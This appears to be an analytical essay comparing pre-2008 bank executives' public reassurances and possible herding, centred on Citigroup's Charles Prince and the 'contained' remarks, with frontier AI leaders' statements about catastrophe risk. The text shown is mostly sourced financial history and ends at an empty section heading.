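# Bank executives' herding before 2008 and AI leaders' statements about catastrophe risk

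## Background: the 2008 crisis, the banks and herding

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on American home loans and became the most severe since the Great Depression. In the years before it, the heads of several of the world's largest banks took similar risks and often described them in similarly reassuring terms. Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, said in July 2007 that his bank was "still dancing". The leaders of the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that their industry might cause a disaster, yet they keep building. Economists call moving with the crowd "herding", a term that may or may not fit either group.

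### How mortgages became bonds, and bonds became CDOs

By the early 2000s many American lenders sold their home loans to securities firms within months, instead of keeping them for thirty years and collecting the payments. The firms pooled thousands of loans and issued bonds whose interest came from the homeowners' monthly payments. They divided each pool into ranked claims, called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche were paid first, while holders of the lowest tranche were paid last, earned the highest interest and took the first losses when homeowners stopped paying. Investors around the world wanted safe assets with a decent return, and the senior tranches, which carried the rating agencies' best grade, triple-A, seemed to offer both.

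Brunnermeier (2009), in *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008*, pointed out that under this arrangement a bank planning to sell a loan carried its risk for only a few months, and so had little incentive to check the application carefully. Lenders relaxed their standards and lent more to subprime borrowers, people with weak credit records. Duca's *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* explains that rising house prices hid the bad loans for a while, because a borrower who fell behind could sell the house at a gain or borrow more against its higher value. Prices grew at double-digit annual rates for 27 months in a row, until early 2006, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits.

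The lower tranches of mortgage bonds were harder to sell, so banks turned to the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. A CDO bought the unwanted tranches of many mortgage bonds, pooled them and issued new tranches against the pool. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) is the official account by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), a ten-member bipartisan body that interviewed more than 700 witnesses. Its chapter on *The CDO Machine* quotes Joe Donovan, a Credit Suisse banker, who said that when nobody stepped up to buy, "we created the investor." About 80 percent of the tranches that CDOs issued got high ratings, according to the FDIC, although the tranches they bought came mostly from the lower-rated end of the mortgage bonds.

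The justification was diversification. For example, a senior claim on two bonds might lose money only if both default. If each bond has a one-in-ten chance of default and the defaults are independent, the claim fails one time in a hundred. If a single cause makes both bonds default together, it fails one time in ten. A nationwide fall in house prices is such a cause. The United States had not had one since the Second World War, as Brunnermeier notes. Rating agencies and many professional investors assumed in their statistical models that house prices in different regions would mostly move separately.

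### Why banks kept the super-senior tranches

The super-senior tranche of a CDO had first claim on the money, ahead even of other triple-A holders. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a regulator's report on the losses of the Swiss bank UBS, the market considered these tranches virtually free of risk, so they paid very little interest and outside investors did not much want them. A bank that wanted to complete a CDO still had to place the top tranche somewhere, and banks increasingly kept it themselves. For a time, the insurer AIG took on much of the risk of default by selling guarantees against it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that when AIG began to slow that business, around the peak in house prices, the securities firms took on a significant share of the risk from their own deals.

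UBS held $50 billion of super-senior tranches when the crisis began, and later wrote them down by about $21.7 billion, booking the reduction in value as a loss. In *Citi's Sub-Prime Related Exposure in Securities and Banking* (2007), Citigroup reported about $43 billion of super-senior exposure. According to HousingWire's summary of the FCIC's findings, Merrill Lynch had $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities, an amount that "startled" its chief executive, Stanley O'Neal.

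Why they held so much remains in dispute. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2011), in *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?*, set out five explanations:

- The holdings were a by-product of the business of making such securities, partly because a seller who keeps some of the goods reassures the buyers.
- From 2002, US rules let banks hold top-rated tranches with less of their owners' money set aside against loss.
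- Pay schemes rewarded traders and executives for the extra yield.
- Managers simply thought the tranches were good investments.
- Very large banks could borrow cheaply for risky purchases because lenders expected the state to rescue them.

Using estimates for American deposit-taking banks, they found that banks active in making these securities held more of them, and that the wish to reassure buyers best fitted the evidence. They found no support for the bad-incentives explanation, and the pattern across bank sizes was evidence against the rescue explanation. I would give these findings less weight than their clarity suggests, because a pattern across many banks cannot establish the motives of the three or four that nearly failed.

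By the same estimates, the median bank held less than 0.2 percent of its assets in such tranches, and even banks with large trading operations averaged about 5 percent. Only a small group of banks invested heavily, and not every large dealer continued to do so. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission noted that some of UBS's competitors had begun to cut back in the third quarter of 2006.

### Leveraged loans

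Cheap credit fed a boom in leveraged loans as well as mortgages, as three dissenting members of the FCIC observed (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*). A leveraged loan is a loan to a company already deep in debt, often to pay for its purchase by a private equity firm. When buyers for these loans disappeared in the summer of 2007, Citigroup wrote down $1.35 billion on loans it had made or promised, compared with the $1.58 billion it lost that quarter on subprime securities, according to The Tech (2007), a student newspaper.

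This distinction matters for interpreting Prince's remark about dancing. The FCIC put the remark in the heading of a section on leveraged loans and commercial real estate in *All In*, another chapter of its report, but the losses that overwhelmed Citigroup came from mortgages. Citigroup wrote down $17.4 billion on its subprime exposures in the last quarter of 2007.

### Borrowing short and lending long

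Banks borrow money that their lenders can soon ask for back, and put it into assets that take years to pay off. Ordinary banks do this with deposits. The investment banks did it largely with repos, in which a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next morning, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short-term loan with the security as collateral. If the lenders don't renew their loans, the bank has to find the cash the day they fall due. A run, in which many lenders pull out at once, can ruin a bank that would otherwise survive.

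Thin capital made this worse. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its owners' money against $383.6 billion of liabilities, and was borrowing between $50 billion and $70 billion overnight, according to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission figures in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. A fall of about 3 percent in the value of its assets would have wiped out the owners' money. Its treasurer told the Commission that he had never worried about losing repo lending until the week the bank was sold.

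Brunnermeier uses an example to show how a fall in prices forces investors to sell. An investor buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of debt. The assets fall to $95 million, which halves the investor's own money to $5 million. To return to its original ratio of ten dollars of assets for every dollar of its own money, it can hold only $50 million of assets, so it must sell $45 million worth while prices are low. Those sales push the price down further, and others who hold the same assets then have to sell as well. Owning the same assets as one's peers was therefore dangerous regardless of the assets' quality.

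### From the peak in house prices to the rescues

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | US house prices peak on the Case-Shiller index | FDIC |
| April 2007 | New Century, a leading subprime lender, files for bankruptcy | Duca |
| June 2007 | Two Bear Stearns hedge funds struggle to meet demands for collateral | Brunnermeier |
| 9 August 2007 | The French bank BNP Paribas freezes withdrawals from three funds; lending between banks seizes up, and the European Central Bank injects €95 billion | Brunnermeier |
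| 4 November 2007 | Citigroup discloses $55 billion of subprime exposure and expects it to cost $8 billion to $11 billion in revenue | Citigroup |
| March 2008 | Clients and lenders desert Bear Stearns; JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy it, with a $30 billion loan from the Federal Reserve | FDIC |
| 7 September 2008 | The US government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | FDIC |
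| 14 September 2008 | Merrill Lynch announces its sale to Bank of America for $50 billion | Brunnermeier |
| 15 September 2008 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | FDIC |
| 16 September 2008 | The Federal Reserve organizes an $85 billion rescue of AIG and takes a stake of about 80 percent | Brunnermeier |
| Autumn 2008 | A $700 billion government plan leads to forced injections of capital into banks; Citigroup needs further help in November | Brunnermeier |

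Prince lost his job early in this sequence. He stepped down on the day of Citigroup's November disclosure, and the next day its shares closed at their lowest in more than four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uncertainty is a drag on Citigroup*.

Members of the FCIC disagreed about why so many firms failed together. The majority, describing how the big investment banks had financed themselves, wrote that "too many of them were thinking alike" (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission). Hennessey and colleagues distinguished two ways firms can fail together. In contagion, one firm's failure drags down the firms it owes money to. In a common shock, unconnected firms fail at about the same time because they have made similar bad bets on housing. Some managers, they wrote, made that bet knowingly, while others paid too little attention to it. They also noted that Britain, Spain and Australia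 had housing bubbles despite quite different systems of mortgage finance, and blamed abundant cheap credit worldwide. If they are right, much of the similarity between banks came from outside pressure on all of them and would have arisen even if bankers had paid no attention to their rivals.

### Herding, and other reasons for sounding alike

Herding means doing or saying something because one's peers do, rather than because one's own evidence supports it. Similar behavior alone does not prove herding. Suppose a whole concert audience is standing as the encore begins. Perhaps everyone heard the same superb performance, and each listener would have stood even if alone. Perhaps the front rows stood, and the people behind them had to stand to see. Or some listeners may have thought the performance was poor but stood because they didn't want to be the only ones in their row still sitting.

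Concertgoers who stand because they all heard the same fine playing are acting on common information, not herding. Those who stand because their neighbors are blocking their view are under competitive pressure. Those who stand to avoid looking rude are herding to protect their reputation. These groups would look the same in a photograph, but we might be able to tell them apart by changing the hall. Steeper seating would let people who only wanted a view sit down, and darkness would do the same for people who feared looking rude. People who stood because they loved the music would keep standing in both cases.

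The banks' common information included the triple-A ratings and a history of house prices with no nationwide fall. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it, and the bank kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests sincere belief that they were safe. But the rivals who cut back in 2006 had access to much the same information, so shared evidence cannot fully explain the banks' behavior. UBS had also publicly set a goal of overtaking its direct competitors. Brunnermeier writes that by early 2007 many observers worried about a credit bubble but still thought it more profitable to ride it than to bet against it.

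In 2008 Lehman Brothers needed to raise money by selling new shares. By Brunnermeier's account, it held back because a bank that did so alone would look desperate, whereas a joint effort by all the banks would not have given that impression. In this case, acting alone would have hurt the firm's standing with investors. Reputational herding in the narrower sense concerns a leader's own standing, which suffers more from being wrong alone than from being wrong with everyone else.

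### Frontier AI firms and the test of a comparison

Frontier AI firms are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Catastrophe risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A bank's losses fall first on its owners and lenders, even if many others suffer later, while an AI catastrophe would fall on people with no stake in any of the firms. A risk statement is a public remark about how likely or how bad a loss might be. Historians can compare a banker's risk statement from 2007 with the write-downs of 2008, but nobody can yet check a statement about human extinction in this way.

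Pairing quotations from the two industries proves very little. A comparison is useful where the same cause operates in both, and establishing that requires identifying the conditions that made a pressure effective on the banks and then looking for them in AI. For example, lenders who financed a bank overnight could leave the next morning if they became alarmed, which gave its chief executive a reason to sound calm. If an AI firm's backers cannot withdraw their money overnight, an equally calm statement from its leader needs another explanation, and a reform that would have freed the banker to speak might do nothing for the AI firm.

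## What Citigroup's chief executive meant by "still dancing"

Charles Prince made the remark in Japan in July 2007, in an interview with the Financial Times. The International Business Times dates it to 9 July, three months after the subprime lender New Century went bankrupt. Prince began with a warning that people usually leave out when they quote him: "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated." But until it stopped, he said, "you've got to get up and dance", and Citigroup was still dancing.

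Liquidity here meant money from investors willing to buy new loans. According to Time, which quoted the newspaper's report the same day, Prince expected the party to end at some point but thought there was so much liquidity that the turmoil in subprime mortgages would not disrupt it. He also denied that Citigroup, one of the biggest lenders to private equity deals, was pulling back. According to Private Equity International's summary of the interview, *Prince says liquidity will continue fuelling buyout boom* (2013), he expected deeper "pools of liquidity" than in the past to keep the buyouts going.

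Prince said that the boom would end, that subprime losses would not end it, and that Citigroup would carry on in the meantime. He turned out to be wrong about subprime. Investors stopped buying buyout loans that same summer, as the mortgage losses spread.

### How a bank gets stuck with a buyout loan

A private equity firm buys a company largely with borrowed money. Its bank promises the loan when the deal is signed, and plans to sell most of it to investors and keep a fee. Suppose a bank promises $5 billion for a fee of 2 percent, or $100 million. If investors take the whole loan at full price, the bank earns $100 million and carries little further risk. If they will pay only 95 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $250 million on the sale, or $150 million after the fee. It can refuse to sell at that price, but then it is left holding a loan it had planned to sell. The "music" was investors'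 demand for these loans, and banks had to promise the loans before they knew whether that demand would last.

Demand had already faltered at Citigroup. Its finance chief, Gary Crittenden, said the bank had failed to sell the debt on four deals in the second quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the finance blog post *Citi May Be Stuck With Bridge Loans* (Calculated Risk, 2007). That quarter ended nine days before Prince's remark, and Citigroup expected similar trouble in the third. Even so, Crittenden told investors that the bank was "comfortable with the credit quality" of the loans and called private equity "an enormous engine of growth", the International Business Times reported.

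Citigroup badly wanted such an engine. It had grown for years by buying other companies, but by Prince's time it was too large for that to work well. With revenue of about $100 billion a year, it would have had to buy a business with $10 billion of revenue to grow by 10 percent. Prince told students at NYU Stern, a business school, that people no longer asked him whether Citigroup was too big to manage and instead asked, "Are you too big to grow?"

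### Buyouts, not mortgages

Prince gave his fullest explanation on 17 March 2010, in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). When the Commission's lawyer read him both halves of the remark, Prince thanked him for "the courtesy of using the entire quote". Prince said he had been talking about loans to private equity firms and that the remark had "nothing to do with the mortgage business".

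Prince had an obvious motive for saying so in 2010, after mortgage losses had destroyed his reputation, but readers in 2007 had understood him the same way. Time discussed the remark as a comment on private equity, as did a hostile Mail & Guardian column, *Bubble, bubble, toil and trouble* (2007). It is a mistake to think he was talking about mortgages, though professional investors have made it too. *Shadow Dancing*, a commentary from the bond investment firm PIMCO, says that Prince "danced with subprime mortgages".

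Prince overstated his case when he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that mortgages and CDOs had not been "on the radar screen at all" at the time of his "still dancing" remark. By the newspaper's account, he had considered whether subprime trouble could stop the buyout boom and had judged that it could not. But he seems not to have considered that subprime could hurt Citigroup through its own holdings.

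### The losses on each business

Citigroup gave a first estimate of its third-quarter losses on 1 October 2007. Calculated Risk (2007), in *Citi*, quoted the figures from MarketWatch: $1.4 billion on buyout loans, $1.3 billion on subprime securities, and $600 million in credit trading. At that point, the estimated losses were about the same on buyout lending, which Prince had been asked about, and on subprime, which he had dismissed.

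The further $8 billion to $11 billion in subprime losses that Citigroup announced in November was six to eight times the loss on buyout loans it had announced in October. Prince kept his job after the October announcement but not after the November one. In a Spectator column, *How Prince lost the plot*, Cottrell (2007) attributed his departure to the loss on mortgage-backed securities.

Prince described that week to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. On a Saturday in late October, Crittenden called him as he was driving home. The two had been discussing a possible loss of $200 million or $300 million, and Crittenden now put it at $8 billion. Prince told his wife that he would resign if the figure proved right. On Monday he worked through the analysis with Crittenden, became convinced, and handed his resignation to the lead director. Several board members argued with him for the next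 few days before they accepted it.

Prince said he did not know in August 2007 that Citigroup held its super-senior tranches, and that he first heard they were a problem between mid-September and the end of October. If that is true, he cannot have been weighing their risk against the pressure to keep up with rivals when he spoke in July. The dancing remark is good evidence of how he saw buyout lending, but very little evidence of why Citigroup held the assets that nearly made it fail.

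### What he told the public and the board in August

By August many investors had stopped buying buyout loans, and Prince gave another interview, to the New York Times. He said plenty of people on Wall Street were scared. "We are not scared. We are not panicked. We are not rattled," the International Business Times quoted him as saying of Citigroup. He conceded that there had been a "great liquidity excess" and that loan buyers had pulled back. But he thought the borrowers were doing fine, and he said deals were still going through on more traditional terms. He expected Citigroup's performance to outlast the turbulence.

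He sounded different in private. In his monthly letter to Citigroup's directors on 15 August, he wrote of the credit markets, "Whatever you have read, the reality is probably worse." He called the situation difficult and dangerous, with few precedents. The Commission's lawyer read the letter back to him in 2010.

These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a chief executive can think that a market is in serious danger and that his own bank will cope. Some of the difference may also reflect new information, since conditions were changing quickly that month and lending between banks seized up on 9 August. Still, someone who read only the newspaper interview would have been much less worried than a director who read the letter. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the press coverage at the time was probably mixed, and that he had wanted the directors to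 understand that the problems were real.

I doubt the letter shows that Prince privately foresaw disaster. Citigroup had just reported the best six months in its history. Asked when he had realized that conditions were no longer normal, Prince said mid-October, when the rating agencies cut large numbers of mortgage securities to junk. In the letter he named two credit problems, leveraged lending and subprime, and discussed leveraged lending first. He wrote that Citigroup was exposed to subprime only "to a more limited degree". He did not mention CDOs, although two weeks earlier he had been e-mailed a presentation with an estimate of $50 billion to $100 billion in CDO losses across the industry.

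### The dinner at the New York Fed

Prince argued in 2010 that no large bank could have stopped making buyout loans by itself, and he thought it "impossible" for any one institution to announce that it would. Private equity firms had played the banks off against one another until the terms were poor for the lenders. He said the loans were legal and the question was whether they were smart. He also could not telephone his rivals and propose that they all tighten their terms, because lawyers would have told him that he would go to jail for it, a reference to the laws against collusion between competitors.

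The Commission's lawyer read Prince a passage from the memoir of Henry Paulson, who was Treasury secretary in 2007. Paulson describes a dinner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 26 June 2007, thirteen days before Prince's remark about dancing. According to Paulson, Prince asked whether regulators could do something to "order us not to take all these risks".

Prince confirmed that he had asked the question, though he was unsure of the date. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, had organized the dinner, and the heads of almost all the big banks and securities firms attended. Prince said the conversation had turned to private equity loans. He told the group that no firm could back away alone and that the firms could not agree to do so together, so the officials should consider "directing us to tighten up".

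Prince repeated the argument in public on 8 April 2010, in testimony to the Commission. He said that a bank that pulled back would have lost market share and key employees, and that it could not tell its bankers it was sitting out "and expect to have any people left". Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice chairman and a former Republican congressman, was unimpressed and told him, "You weren't going to be the lemming that stopped," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Naked Capitalism, a finance blog.

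The blogger who relayed the exchange doubted that Prince had ever asked regulators to step in, and wanted to see evidence. Paulson's memoir, published after the crisis, provides some. His account and Prince's confirmation both rely on memory, but Paulson had no evident reason to make Prince look better, and the two men agree on the substance.

### Recklessness, a trap or an excuse

The remark has at least three possible readings. Prince may have been reckless, he may have been honestly describing a trap, or he may have claimed only later that he was trapped, to excuse himself.

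There is a fairly good case that Prince was reckless. He knew the boom would end, and by late June he knew the loan terms were bad for lenders. Citigroup had four deals' worth of debt it could not sell. He still told a newspaper that the bank was not pulling back. The blogger Yves Smith, whom Time magazine quoted at the time, thought him "supremely confident in his ability to know when to exit". Smith pointed out that when everyone plans to stay until the last moment, conditions can change faster than any of them expects, which is roughly what happened.

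I think Prince underestimated this risk, whereas recklessness usually means seeing a risk clearly and ignoring it. At a 2007 meeting, senior bank supervisors concluded that Citigroup's senior management "did not fully appreciate the market risk" of the buyout loans it had promised to make, or of its super-senior tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quoted the New York Fed's minutes of that meeting at the April hearing. Prince's confidence about subprime in July fits the supervisors' description, as does Crittenden's comfort with the quality of the loans.

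Evidence from 2007 also supports reading Prince's remark as a description of a trap. He said "you've got to" dance, which suggests he felt forced to. Time's writer called his account "quite an elegant explanation" of why bubbles last: a banker can't know when the music will stop, and would be crazy to give up a year or more of fees by leaving early.

Time argues that staying was profitable, whereas Prince said in 2010 that leaving was impossible. His request at the dinner supports his version, because a banker who was simply happy to collect the fees would have had little reason to ask the government to intervene. But the request is not conclusive. Prince described the terms as too generous to private equity firms, and an order for every bank to tighten them would have made the banks' lending more profitable as well as safer. He may have wanted protection from his customers as much as from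 risk.

His conduct elsewhere also raises a doubt about the word "impossible". In the August letter he told directors that Citigroup's US consumer business had chosen not to originate the more aggressive subprime mortgages. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had turned down a deal with Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, and several other deals that would have brought in lower-quality assets. So Citigroup could stay out of at least part of a booming business while its rivals profited from it.

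This abstention was far from complete. The same letter acknowledged that the bank had bought some of these mortgages in portfolios and had packaged other lenders' subprime loans into securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that Citigroup also bought Argent, a unit of Ameriquest, in the year Ameriquest collapsed. And buyout lending may have been harder to give up than consumer mortgages, if investment bankers were the most likely to leave. But Prince's experience with subprime suggests that abstaining was possible, though costly.

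I don't think Prince made up his explanation afterwards. Its main parts were in place before the crisis had harmed him. His remark was about buyouts and described a compulsion, and two weeks earlier he had asked regulators for an order binding everyone. He may have added some details later, such as the claim that his bankers would have walked out, which does not appear in the 2007 reports of what he said. He conceded in 2010 that the remark had been "either unartfully phrased or too artfully phrased", which seems fair. In public he had left out the bad terms and the plea to regulators, and without them he sounded cheerful.

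Prince's explanation becomes an excuse only if someone applies it to the mortgage losses, which he mostly did not do. He defended those by saying that almost nobody had thought the super-senior tranches could fail and that he would have sounded "like a lunatic" if he had ordered his traders to sell them. At the April hearing he apologized that Citigroup's management had been "not more prescient", according to Mother Jones' *Citi’s Fallen Gurus Repent*. That apology was for missing a danger, but in buyout lending he had seen one, at least in outline, and had kept going because his rivals did.

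## What other bank leaders said before the crash

In March 2007, four months before Prince's interview, senior financiers and officials were already calling the trouble in subprime mortgages "contained". Subprime lenders were closing, and stock markets had just dropped sharply. On 6 March, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told reporters in Tokyo that there were some credit issues, "but they're largely contained", according to FloorDaily's *U.S. Treasury Sec. Says Housing Risk Contained* (2007).

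A week later, on Goldman Sachs' quarterly conference call, UBS analyst Glenn Schorr said everyone was trying to work out whether they were "whistling past the graveyard or watching a slow-moving train wreck". David Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, replied that he had seen no contagion in the credit markets. He told another analyst that the difficulty had so far been "largely contained to the sub-prime market", according to Goldman Sachs' *Q1 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript* (2007). The next day Chris O'Meara, the finance chief of Lehman Brothers, called subprime mortgage risks "well contained", according to Onaran (2007) in *Lehman Calls Subprime Mortgage Risks `Well-Contained'*.

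Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave his famous version two weeks later. Bernanke (2007), in *The economic outlook*, told Congress on 28 March that the effect of subprime on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". So Viniar and O'Meara were not repeating his testimony. Paulson's remark is the earliest of the four, though someone else may well have used the word before him. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs until 2006, and he and Viniar both said "largely contained", a week apart. That could easily be coincidence, since "contained" is an ordinary way to describe a problem that has not spread.

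The speakers were also making different claims. Viniar was describing the market up to that day, and he was roughly right. Bernanke was forecasting the economy. He reasoned that adjustable-rate subprime loans were slightly less than 10 percent of all mortgages and that other borrowers were still paying on time. He added that the housing slump could be worse than he expected and that subprime might aggravate it, but people rarely quote that caveat. O'Meara was mainly talking about Lehman's own earnings, though he also said that subprime would not "create a big event in the economy".

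Both forecasts failed. Henn (2007) reported in *Changing their subprime tune* that by October, Paulson and Bernanke each saw a significant risk to the economy. At a later hearing, Senator Charles Schumer told Bernanke that subprime had proved to be "a contagion" (Joint Economic Committee, *The Economic Outlook*).

Investors wanted to hear that the problem was contained. The day before O'Meara spoke, Lehman's shares had their largest fall in about five years. On the day he spoke, they were down as much as 5.5 percent before his comments and closed down 0.6 percent. "We all breathe a little easier," Schorr told him. Onaran reported that Guy-Max Delphin, an analyst at a fund that owned Lehman shares, predicted that Bear Stearns would make "similar comments" the next day and that markets would then worry less.

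### The statements and what followed

Some of the best-known quotations from this period are much easier to trace than others. AIG's *Q2 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript* (2007) records the words of Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit that sold guarantees on CDOs. Bloomberg reported a remark by Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, on the day he made it, and Calculated Risk (2007) reproduced the report in *JPMorgan*. American Banker's *2Q Earnings* and CNNMoney's *Spectacular subprime fiascos* (2007) quoted Jeffrey Edwards, Merrill Lynch's finance chief, in the same words.

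The quotations from Stanley O'Neal of Merrill and Richard Fuld of Lehman are less reliable, because both come from *10 Gaffes by Doomed CEOs*, a list Newman compiled after the crash. Newman dates O'Neal's remark to a London conference on 28 July 2007, a Saturday. Euromoney's *Stan O'Neal interview* places O'Neal at its London forum in late June, so Newman's date is probably a month late. The error is unfair to O'Neal, because rating agencies downgraded many mortgage securities in July, after he had probably spoken. Kenneth Lewis of Bank of America gave his assurance in a 2008 interview, which the Los Angeles Times' *Dropping the (crystal) ball* quoted later that year.

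Much of the evidence about what the firms knew comes from documents that investigators obtained after the crisis. These documents include the e-mails and phone calls in the *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010) and the internal presentations described in HousingWire's *Merrill hid $30.4 billion in mortgage securities*. JPMorgan's Dimon gave his own account of the second half of 2007 in his *Letter to Shareholders*.

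| Date and speaker | Words | What the firm knew | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2007, David Viniar, Goldman Sachs | "largely contained to the sub-prime market" | It had decided in December to cut its subprime risk | Gains on bets against mortgages outweighed its losses in the third quarter | Goldman Sachs; *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* |
| 14 March 2007, Chris O'Meara, Lehman Brothers | "well contained" | About a quarter of its new mortgage loans were subprime | Bankruptcy in September 2008 | Onaran |
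| Probably late June 2007, Stanley O'Neal, Merrill Lynch | "reasonably well contained" | It had become the top underwriter of subprime mortgage securities | He left in November | Newman; CNNMoney |
| July 2007, Jeffrey Edwards, Merrill Lynch | "limited, contained, and appropriately marked" | It held $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities | $7.9 billion of write-downs, announced in October | American Banker; HousingWire; CNNMoney |
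| 18 July 2007, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase | "kind of a little freeze in the marketplace" | Demand for buyout debt was drying up | The investment bank's return on equity fell to 4 percent in the second half | Calculated Risk; Dimon |
| 9 August 2007, Joseph Cassano, AIG | hard to see AIG "losing $1 in any of those transactions" | Goldman Sachs was demanding $1.2 billion in collateral | AIG paid $450 million the next day; the government rescued it in September 2008 | AIG; *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* |
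| 16 June 2008, Richard Fuld, Lehman Brothers | "Our capital and liquidity positions have never been stronger" | It needed to raise new capital that year | Bankruptcy three months later | Newman; Brunnermeier |
| 9 July 2008, Kenneth Lewis, Bank of America | "we do not expect to cut the dividend" | Other banks were cutting theirs, and its share price implied that investors expected a cut | It halved the dividend on 6 October | Los Angeles Times |

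### What the reassurances left out

Lehman and Merrill both cited revenue to show that their subprime business was small. O'Meara said that subprime had supplied about 3 percent of Lehman's revenue over the past six quarters. Edwards said that mortgages had supplied less than 2 percent of Merrill's, also over six quarters. Viniar made a similar point less precisely when he called Goldman's mortgage business "modestly sized".

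Revenue doesn't measure how much a business can lose. Suppose a bank holds $30 billion of super-senior tranches that earn 0.2 percent a year more than the bank pays to finance them. They bring in $60 million a year, which a large bank's shareholders would barely notice. If the tranches then lose a quarter of their value, the bank loses $7.5 billion.

Merrill was in roughly this position. Its internal presentations showed that top officials knew it was heavily exposed to CDOs and did not tell investors, according to HousingWire. Traders called the portfolio the "Voldemort Book", after the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid saying. The journalist Greg Farrell reports the nickname in a book that InvestmentNews reviewed in *The cause of Merrill’s downfall?*

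The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) discussed referring Merrill to the Justice Department in October 2010. Martens and Martens (2019), in *The Criminal Case Against Merrill Lynch*, quote the referral's allegation that O'Neal and Edwards had made "materially false and misleading representations and omissions" about the CDO holdings. A referral is only a request for prosecutors to investigate, and no criminal prosecution followed. O'Neal's surprise at the $30.4 billion figure also suggests that he knew less than some of his employees.

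Lehman's directors also got a cheerful account. Five days before O'Meara's call, Franks (2007) sent an internal e-mail, *Board Presentation*, relaying instructions for briefing the board about subprime. Franks wrote that the board was "not sophisticated" on the subject and that the executive giving the talk wanted little detail. The executive wanted to be candid about the risks "but be optimistic and constructive". Prince, by contrast, was more pessimistic with Citigroup's directors than with the newspapers.

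AIG's case is the best documented, and it is more complicated than Cassano's famous sentence suggests. AIG had guaranteed $64 billion of super-senior claims on CDOs that contained some subprime debt. Tom Cholnoky, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, had asked what economic conditions could cause losses on them. AIG's chief risk officer had just explained that each claim had to avoid losses in 99.85 percent of simulations of a severe recession. Cassano then said it was hard to see a loss "within any kind of realm of reason". Cholnoky agreed and said the market was overreacting. Martin Sullivan, AIG's chief executive, added that this was why he was "sleeping a little bit easier at night".

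Cholnoky's colleagues on Goldman's trading side were much less relaxed. On 27 July they had demanded $1.8 billion of collateral from AIG because, by their prices, the guaranteed claims had lost value. They cut the demand to $1.2 billion on 2 August, and Cassano received an e-mail with the new figure. Goldman had also begun buying protection against a default by AIG itself.

Andrew Forster, who worked for Cassano, had told a colleague on 11 July to expect "enormous downgrades on the stuff we got". He joined Cassano on the August call and told Cholnoky that the unit was "extremely comfortable" with the deals it had picked. Neither man mentioned Goldman's demand in his answers to Cholnoky.

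Cassano's sentence is defensible if read literally, because he was talking about losses from mortgage defaults, while Goldman's demand was based on market prices. But AIG had promised to hand over cash when prices fell, whether or not the defaults happened. By the end of June 2008 it had handed over $13.2 billion on these contracts.

### Diversification, experience and the other banks

Diversification was the second most common reassurance, after containment. Viniar credited Goldman's record quarter partly to "the diversity of our business mix". Dimon used the same words in JPMorgan's results four months later (Langton, 2007, *J.P. Morgan earnings rise 21%*). Edwards said subprime was only part of Merrill's broader business, and Sullivan opened AIG's call by praising its "diversified global business portfolio".

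AIG's leaders also appealed to experience. Sullivan cited more than 50 years of experience in subprime lending. That August, Prince similarly said that Citigroup's team had been through this before.

Diversification can protect a bank, because one with five large businesses can usually survive trouble in one of them. But it offers much less protection if many firms hold the same assets and all have to sell at once. Most of the leaders in the table did not discuss that possibility in the remarks that made them famous. AIG's presentation listed guarantees from specialist bond insurers, such as MBIA and Ambac, among the company's protections. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later named both insurers among the firms with the greatest losses on CDOs, alongside AIG, Citigroup, Merrill and UBS.

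People inside the banks could see how trouble might spread from firm to firm. On 11 May 2007 Craig Broderick of Goldman Sachs wrote to colleagues that the firm was considering large cuts to the values it placed on its mortgage securities. He warned that the cuts would also hurt Goldman's clients, because lenders would demand more collateral from them. He wanted a survey of the most vulnerable clients and the "knock on implications". Dimon came closest to saying something like this in public. He warned that if the freeze continued, "the Street", meaning Wall Street's banks as a group, would take on many loans it could not sell.

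Shared information explains much of the agreement in March 2007. The figures available then showed that most borrowers outside subprime were paying on time. Bernanke had no bank's share price to protect, and he reached the same conclusion as O'Meara, although a central banker has his own reasons not to alarm people. Shared information explains Edwards's July statement much less well, because he was describing Merrill's own holdings, which the firm knew far more about than any outsider did.

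### Those who broke ranks

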